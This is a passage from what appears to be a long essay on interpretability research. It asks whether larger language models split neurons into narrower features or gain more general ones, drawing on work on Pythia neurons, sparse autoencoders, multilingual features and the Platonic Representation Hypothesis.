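| The best neuron also responds to an equal number of unrelated tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The two lower scores are identical, but only one comes from a split. In both cases, a probe with a few more neurons could recover the feature, so raising $k$ doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Precision and recall can help distinguish them. For compound words, which small models represent in superposition, Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons had higher recall than precision, as in the last row.

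They also describe two neurons in Pythia-6.9B that look like the result of a split. One responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. The other responds to every passive verb, and also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Together they cover much of what a general verb neuron would. Confirming a split would require finding a neuron in a smaller model that responds to both kinds of verb. The larger model might always have divided verbs this way, and the smaller ones might have too.

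Gurnee and colleagues similarly found neurons that respond to the names of players of particular sports, rather than one neuron for all athletes. Most of these neurons respond to anything about their sport, and the one for ice hockey seems to respond to Canada. If a smaller model did have an athlete neuron, these neurons would not simply divide up what it covered, since they respond to stadiums and scores as well as people. Real neurons may rarely fit the formal definition of a split, in which narrower units together cover exactly what the broad one did.

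### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French in both small and large models. To see how much each neuron mattered, they set its activation to zero on every token and measured the model's loss. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

Splitting is one possible explanation. The larger model might have several neurons for different kinds of French, so removing one would affect only part of the text. But Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations of neurons of this type on every token, partly to check that a supposed French neuron didn't respond only to, say, French nouns. If the neuron in the largest model also responds to French in general, it isn't a narrower version of the one in the smallest.

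The larger model might also have near-duplicates of the neuron, like those in GPT-2 medium, which would still signal French when one of them is off. Or it might spread the same information over many neurons that also do other things. Gurnee and colleagues studied a different set of neurons, which respond to facts about people, and found that switching off any one of them had very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that either other neurons compensated or the model had already worked out the fact in an earlier layer.

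Removing the neuron has an effect 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. This is what one would expect if both models used roughly the same fraction of their neurons for French and each of those neurons contributed about equally. Two models are too few to establish such a rule, though, and the match may be a coincidence.

Removing several French neurons at once would help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons are duplicates, removing one should do little damage, but removing all of them should do far more than the separate removals combined. If they came from a split, each removal should harm a different part of French, and the damage should roughly add up. Either way, one broad neuron seems to have persisted through a hundredfold increase in parameters, although the model came to depend on it much less.

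### Splitting in sparse autoencoders

The clearest pictures of splitting come from sparse autoencoders, whose entries split as the dictionary grows. One example from Bricken and colleagues is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 entries has a single entry for base64, which responds to all such strings. The one with 4,096 has three entries, which together seem to cover the same strings:

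- one responds mainly to letters;
- one responds mainly to digits;
- one responds to strings that turn into ordinary text when decoded.

The dictionary with 16,384 entries has many more.

These distinctions can matter for prediction. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token is unlikely to follow another. The entry for digits therefore makes further digits less likely than the entry for letters does.

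General features split as well. The smallest dictionary has an entry for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has an entry for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". One dictionary has more than a hundred entries that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Entries can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a simple tree.

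Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary has room for only one entry per cluster. If so, the narrow features are in the model all along, and a larger dictionary only reveals them. But the model stays the same as the dictionary grows, so these splits don't show whether a larger model would split broad neurons into narrower ones.

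The splitting of features in larger dictionaries is a reasonable source of hypotheses about neurons in larger feed-forward layers, but it isn't evidence that those neurons split in the same way, because the training objectives differ. The autoencoder has to reproduce a fixed set of activations using as few dictionary entries as possible, while the feed-forward layer has to help predict text, usually without any direct reward for keeping neurons inactive.

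### New entries and restated ones

Even when only the dictionary grows, splitting explains just part of the change. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduces a technique called stitching, which inserts an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reproduces the model's activations more accurately, the entry added missing information. If it reproduces them less accurately, the entry probably repeats something the dictionary already contained, which now counts twice.

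Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers instead compare the direction of each entry in the larger dictionary with all the directions in the smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, they class the entry as new. Otherwise, they class it as a restatement, which can replace the similar entries in the smaller dictionary. They applied this method to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and to two dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2.

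An early estimate from the GPT-2 experiments was that about 65% of a larger dictionary's entries restate what the smaller one had and about 35% are new. The proportion varies with the pair of dictionaries. In the 1,536-entry dictionary, 657 entries (43%) were classed as new compared with the 768-entry one, and 628 of these improved the smaller dictionary when inserted on their own. The proportion also depends on the threshold for counting an entry as new. The thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, were chosen after looking at the data.

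An entry in the larger dictionary that restates one in the smaller dictionary isn't necessarily a product of splitting. For example, both of these GPT-2 dictionaries have an entry for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the entry persisted without splitting. The larger dictionary also has an entry for the phrase "make sure" that has no counterpart in the smaller one. That phrase is useful in manuals, emails and fiction, so a feature can be new without being specialised.

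### The objection that there are no basic units

The same work raises a more fundamental problem. A larger dictionary can create narrow entries by combining features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A dictionary with six entries can have one per feature, so a blue square activates two entries. A dictionary with nine entries can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards dictionaries for using few entries at a time, so the larger one will tend to learn the combinations.

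"Blue" has then split into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles by the formal definition, because the three dictionary entries cover everything blue and no single shape activates two of them. The model still represents colour and shape separately, so this split exists only in the dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's entries. An entry for Einstein, for instance, was roughly a sum of parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concludes that larger dictionaries are unlikely to lead to a single correct list of features, and that dictionary size should depend on the task.

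Feature splitting makes it difficult to compare models of different sizes. If a researcher uses a larger dictionary for the larger model, narrower entries may result from the dictionary's size rather than from the model. Using the same dictionary size for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because the larger model may have more features to fit into it. Neurons avoid this difficulty because the architecture fixes their number. But the researcher still has to choose how broad a feature to look for before checking whether the larger model also has a neuron for it.

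### Looking for a large model's concepts in smaller ones

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, compared features across actual model sizes, using all ten Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 26,074 exam questions on subjects such as physics, law and history. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries on the activations of the largest model, and used a language model to label the entries and check the labels. They then looked for the reliably labelled concepts in the smaller models.

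The models have vectors of different lengths, so an entry from the largest model can't be applied directly to the others. Sawmya and colleagues therefore rotated each smaller model's activations into the largest model's space, choosing the rotation that brought the two sets of activations as close together as possible.

Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated less than 5% of the concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, and the share stayed high in larger models. Most subjects had the same threshold, but business concepts appeared irregularly in much smaller models and became stable only above 1 billion parameters.

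This comparison takes all its concepts from the largest model, so it can't find a broad concept that a small model had and the largest one replaced. If a small model had a single feature for natural science and the largest had separate ones for physics, chemistry and biology, the three could easily look new. The result suggests that larger models add concepts rather than split them, but some of the concepts that look new may have come from splits.

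There is also reason to be cautious about the sudden jump, because the autoencoder allows only one active entry per question and so misses a concept that is present but slightly weaker than another. A fairly small change in how a model arranges its activations could change the count a great deal. Sawmya and colleagues saw large swings when they applied the same autoencoder to earlier stages of the largest model's training. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. They suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features, or that training was temporarily less effective. If it was reorganisation, the jump between model sizes could have a similar cause.

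A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, would treat the models more equally. Each entry in its dictionary has one direction in the small model and another in the large one. An entry strong in both models would represent a feature that persists, while one strong only in the large model might represent a new feature. A split might appear as a broad entry for the small model alongside several narrow ones for the large model. The result would still depend on the size of the dictionary.

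### Following neurons into larger models

The most direct test would be to follow every shared neuron in a small model into larger models of the same family, such as Pythia. The matches Dravid and colleagues found between families can identify the neurons to start from.

For each shared neuron in Pythia-160M, one would find its best match in Pythia-6.9B. This requires about 19 billion correlations, a fourteenth of the number needed to match Pythia-6.9B with another model of its size. One would then check whether a small group of Pythia-6.9B neurons predicts the Pythia-160M neuron better than the best match does. Gurnee and colleagues propose a version of this check, in which a sparse probe predicts a broad neuron's activation from the sum of several narrower ones.

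| Fate of the small model's neuron | Best single match | Best small group | Neurons in the group are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Strong | Hardly better | – |
| Splits | Weak | Strong | One at a time |
| Its feature moves into superposition | Weak | Strong | Together |
| Its feature disappears | Weak | Weak | – |

The threshold for a strong match should depend on how well models of equal size match each other. The five versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their random seed would provide this baseline. If a neuron has a correlation of only 0.6 with its counterpart in another version of the same model, a correlation of 0.6 in a larger model is not evidence of a split. One would also have to choose the group of neurons on one sample of text and test it on another, because with over 500,000 neurons available, some group will fit almost anything by chance.

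Uneven splits are harder to detect. Suppose a neuron for capitals is active on 4% of tokens, and the larger model divides these among three neurons, with 50% going to one for abbreviations, 30% to one for Python constants and 20% to one for shouting. If all the neurons are simply on or off, the original neuron's correlations with the three new ones are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.44, clearly lower than they would be with an intact neuron. Now suppose a code neuron is active on 12% of tokens, and in the larger model a new neuron responds to JavaScript, which makes up 1% of all tokens, in its place. The code neuron's correlation with its original version is still 0.95, so it would count as persisting even though it no longer responds to JavaScript.

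Splitting differs from simple addition in whether the broad neuron still responds to the narrow case. If the code neuron still activates on JavaScript after the JavaScript neuron appears, the larger model has added a feature. If the code neuron no longer activates on JavaScript but still activates on Python, it has begun to split.

The test should also run in the other direction, starting from the larger model's shared neurons. If one of these has no good match in the smaller model, a sparse probe can help show whether its feature is in superposition there or missing. The probe's score should rise steadily with $k$, the number of neurons it uses, if the feature is in superposition. If the feature is missing, even 256 neurons should predict it poorly.

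## Evidence that larger models form more general features

The best evidence for the general-features account comes from studies that don't look at single neurons. One found that a larger model shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model. Others found that more capable models are more alike in which pictures or texts they represent as similar. These studies measure different things from the tests on the Pile, which explains most of their apparent conflict with the evidence of growing specialisation.

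### One meaning in several languages

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a comparison in which researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, and they activated a feature for largeness. Features that track the language of the question then determined whether the answer was in English, French or Chinese.

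The researchers obtained these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Its features are therefore dictionary entries rather than neurons. In the "small" example, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the computation were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagram for each language.

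To test whether the features carry the meaning, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of the question. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength for this to work, so they probably capture only part of what the model does.

The researchers then measured how common such sharing is. They took paragraphs on many topics, each with translations, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. If $A$ is the set of features active on the English version and $B$ the set active on the French one, the overlap is

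$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and 40 are shared, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Sharing is greatest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers are mostly specific to one language. The increase over the smaller model is especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so similar spellings can't be the main reason for the increase.

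This is the most direct support for the general-features account, but it compares only two models. The post doesn't report their sizes or whether their training data had the same mix of languages. If the larger model's data included more Chinese, that alone might have improved its Chinese features. The overlap also depends on the dictionary. A dictionary with finer entries might have separate entries for "large" in French and Chinese, which would lower the overlap even if the model were unchanged.

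Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in models they trained themselves. Their models used very similar features across languages, and the language-specific steps came in later layers. This makes it unlikely that shared features are peculiar to Claude. But their main comparison is between models trained on different mixtures of languages, so it doesn't show what happens as models grow.

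Counts of language-specific neurons are also inconclusive. If larger models shared more between languages, a smaller fraction of their neurons might be specific to one language. In the three models that Armstrong and colleagues studied, each from a different family, this fraction falls and then rises with size. The neurons specific to Spanish and Chinese are concentrated in the final layers, which fits the idea that models work out an answer with shared features and then put it into a particular language.

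Tang and colleagues, by contrast, remarked that neurons in larger models tend to be specific to a single language. This and Anthropic's finding could both be true if larger models gained language-specific neurons near the output and shared features in the middle. Measuring both in each layer, across several sizes of one multilingual model family, would test this.

### Breadth of context and breadth of meaning

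A feature can be general in the contexts where it applies, which is the opposite of being specialised, or in its meaning, which is close to the opposite of being selective. A feature for "opposite of" that works in English, French and Chinese applies in many contexts but represents one precise relation between words, so it is general only in the first sense. A feature for plural nouns is general in both senses.

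The general-features account is about the range of contexts in which a feature applies. The evidence that larger models have more selective shared neurons has more to do with how broad a neuron's meaning is, so it doesn't conflict with larger models also having more features like "opposite of".

The selectivity measure for language models can misrepresent how general a neuron is, because it is based on tokens rather than meanings. The neuron in the earlier example, equally aligned with ten forms of one word, had an excess kurtosis of about 95. If it were aligned with ten forms in each of three languages, the figure would fall to about 28, even though the neuron's meaning would be no broader. The measured rise in selectivity therefore suggests that larger Pythia models do not mainly add multilingual neurons of this kind, which is unsurprising because the Pile is mostly English.

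How general a feature appears also depends on which contexts are compared. Anthropic's test compares text on the same subject in different languages, while the test on the Pile compares code, mathematics and prose in text that is mostly English. A feature can easily be general in the first test and specialised in the second. A feature for mitochondria, for example, might be active in English, French and Chinese, but only in writing about biology.

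Features like this could produce Anthropic's result without any growth in features that apply across subjects. Suppose that a paragraph about cells activates ten features in a small model, and its French translation also activates ten. The two versions share two of 18 distinct features, an overlap of 11%. A larger model keeps all of these features and adds four that respond to particular parts of the cell in both languages. The two versions now share six of 22 features, or 27%. The overlap has more than doubled, although every added feature is specific to biology.

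The cross-language finding supports the claim that larger models have more features that are general across languages. It is little evidence of whether those features are also useful across subjects, which would have to be true for the general-features account to contradict the evidence from the Pile. One could test this by sorting the features shared between languages by the topics of the paragraphs that activate them. If most of the additional shared features in larger models were active on nearly every topic, the general-features account would have much stronger support.

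### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The other main line of evidence compares whole representations, which are the vectors that models produce for entire pictures or pieces of text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different designs, goals and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and models learn about that world from either.

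Vectors from two models are hard to compare directly, because they may have different lengths and their entries need not correspond. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs each model treats as similar. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose vectors in model A are closest to that of input $i$, and define $N_k^B(i)$ in the same way for model B. With $n$ inputs in total, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

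$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

The comparison between a vision model and a language model uses pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose that $k=2$ and that the vision model places a picture of a beagle closest to pictures of a poodle and a wolf. If the language model places the beagle's caption closest to the captions for the poodle and a kennel, the models share one neighbour out of two, and the beagle contributes 0.5 to the average.

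Using this measure, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker ones were. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score for a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

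"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave less room for differences. Larger models can also represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best solution if there is one. And deep networks seem biased toward simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. The first reason comes closest to an argument for general features, because a model trained on many tasks benefits from features that help with several of them.

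There is a mathematical version for an idealised world, in which each event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A model learns to recognise which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. Two events occur together equally often whether one looks at their pictures or their captions, so a model trained on either ends up with the same similarities. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), researchers give conditions under which models trained separately on pictures and text learn the same representation, except for a rotation.

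### Which parts of the trend survive

Critics have questioned whether larger models agree more or only score higher on similarity measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that size can raise a score. First, some measures give higher scores to vectors with more dimensions, even when the vectors are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. Models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs to compare, while models with 24 and 80 have 1,920, so deeper models are more likely to reach a high score by chance.

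Their solution is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to repeat the whole analysis each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated version of a score $s$ is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both calibrated scores are about 0.14, so the apparent improvement is an effect of size.

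Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, a common measure of the vectors' overall arrangement, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They conclude that the trend in overall arrangement largely disappears, although some correlation remains. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this score much less because two unrelated models share an average of only $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours, however long the vectors are. That is about 0.01 with $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ pictures.

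They therefore propose that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For example, two models may both place a cat closer to a dog than to a car, even if one separates the three sharply and the other barely does. A nearest-neighbour score counts this as agreement, but a measure that uses the distances may not.

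In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are also not especially close matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with much larger collections of pictures and captions. With 15 million to choose from, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models of the same type remained between 0.35 and 0.62. This is probably because a larger collection contains much closer matches, and the two types of model rank different ones as closest. For a captioned picture of a car, the closest other picture might show another car from the same angle, while the closest other caption might describe the same make of car from any angle.

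When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the closest 1% of each collection as neighbours, the score stayed roughly constant, and better language models again agreed more with the vision model. This trend disappeared when they counted only the ten closest neighbours out of a million. Language and vision models therefore seem to share broad categories, and better language models seem to share them more fully, but these results show no similar trend for finer details.

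Researchers disagree about whether the trend continues in recent models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision levelled off among the recent ones when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Better captions may explain part of the difference, but Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

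Size may not be the main cause of the trend. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, a text model with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. It was trained differently, so size may still have an effect in ordinary language models, but the result shows that a model doesn't have to be large to represent text in a similar way to how vision models represent images.

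### More similar representations from specialised features

Even if larger models do become more alike, the features responsible could be specialised. For example, suppose two small models are given 1,000 pieces of code, 100 in each of ten programming languages. If both models recognise all the pieces as code but otherwise arrange them independently, the expected score using ten nearest neighbours is 10/999, or about 0.01. If two larger models both separate the languages but arrange the code within each language independently, every neighbour comes from the other 99 pieces in the same language. The expected score is then 10/99, or about 0.1, a tenfold increase caused by features that are useful only for code.

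More accurate general features could also raise the score, so we can't tell from the score alone which kind of feature a model has gained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that similarity between two models doesn't establish what either of them represents. It suggests that finding this out requires looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

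The Wikipedia captions used in the tests also contain little or no code, so the tests could miss a shift towards code neurons. The agreement between language and vision models also has limited relevance to neurons that two language models share. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and the models agreed closely on which captions were more similar, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models can therefore share fine distinctions that they don't share with vision models, and some of these may be specialised.

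Larger models seem to become more alike even though a smaller fraction of their neurons match. Both can be true because rotating the activation vectors can change every neuron's value without changing which texts have similar vectors, as in the earlier example of 100 features spread over 100 neurons. As models grow, they may represent more of the same information but mix it differently in most of their neurons.

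### General features that neuron matching could miss

The general-features account could still hold if larger models add general features in combinations of neurons. The matching procedure would then find the specialised additions and miss the general ones. Dravid and colleagues note that models may also share structure that doesn't show up as matching neurons, including in attention heads and circuits (groups of components that work together). In the "small" example, the features for opposites have part of their effect by changing which tokens the attention layers attend to, and comparing feed-forward neurons would not capture this.

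This argument works less well for the most common general features, because they should get their own neurons most easily. A feature that is active in many texts causes interference more often when it shares neurons with others. In the allocation model, important features get their own neurons first, and being useful in many domains usually makes a feature more important. The argument works better for general features that are complex or seldom needed, such as one that detects a contradiction. These could rank low enough in importance to remain in combinations of neurons, even in a large model.

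Sparse probes could test whether neuron matching misses growth in general features. Researchers would choose difficult general features in advance, such as contradiction, irony and cause and effect, and measure how well one neuron, ten neurons and a few hundred neurons predict each of them in every size of Pythia. If a few hundred neurons predicted these features much better in larger models but a single neuron predicted them no better, neuron matching would be missing real growth. The test texts would have to come from several domains, because a probe trained only on court rulings might detect legal phrases instead of contradictions.

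### What would favour the general-features account outright

These distinctions do little to weaken the evidence from the Pile. As models grow, code and mathematics can make up a larger share of the texts that most strongly activate shared neurons, even while the models share more features between languages and become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. The findings would contradict each other directly only if the same units, compared across the same contexts, became both more general and more specialised.

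To settle the question, researchers would need to study the added neurons directly. They would need multilingual models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, with at least two trained independently at each size. They would identify the shared neurons that appear only in the larger models and record how active each one is on text in several languages and on several subjects. They would also switch off each neuron and measure on which text the loss rises.

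| Where most added neurons are active and useful | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| Many languages and many subjects | General-features |
| Many languages but one subject | Rarer-features |
| One language but many subjects | Rarer-features, if a language counts as a domain |
| One language and one subject | Rarer-features |

The table assumes that the smaller models' neurons persist in the larger models, since otherwise the added neurons could result from splitting. The table would favour the general-features account outright only if more than half of the added neurons belonged in the first row.

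Repeating the analysis with learned features instead of individual neurons would include general structure that is spread over many neurons. If larger models turned out to add mostly general features but mostly specialised neurons, the general-features account would correctly describe what they learn but not their shared neurons.
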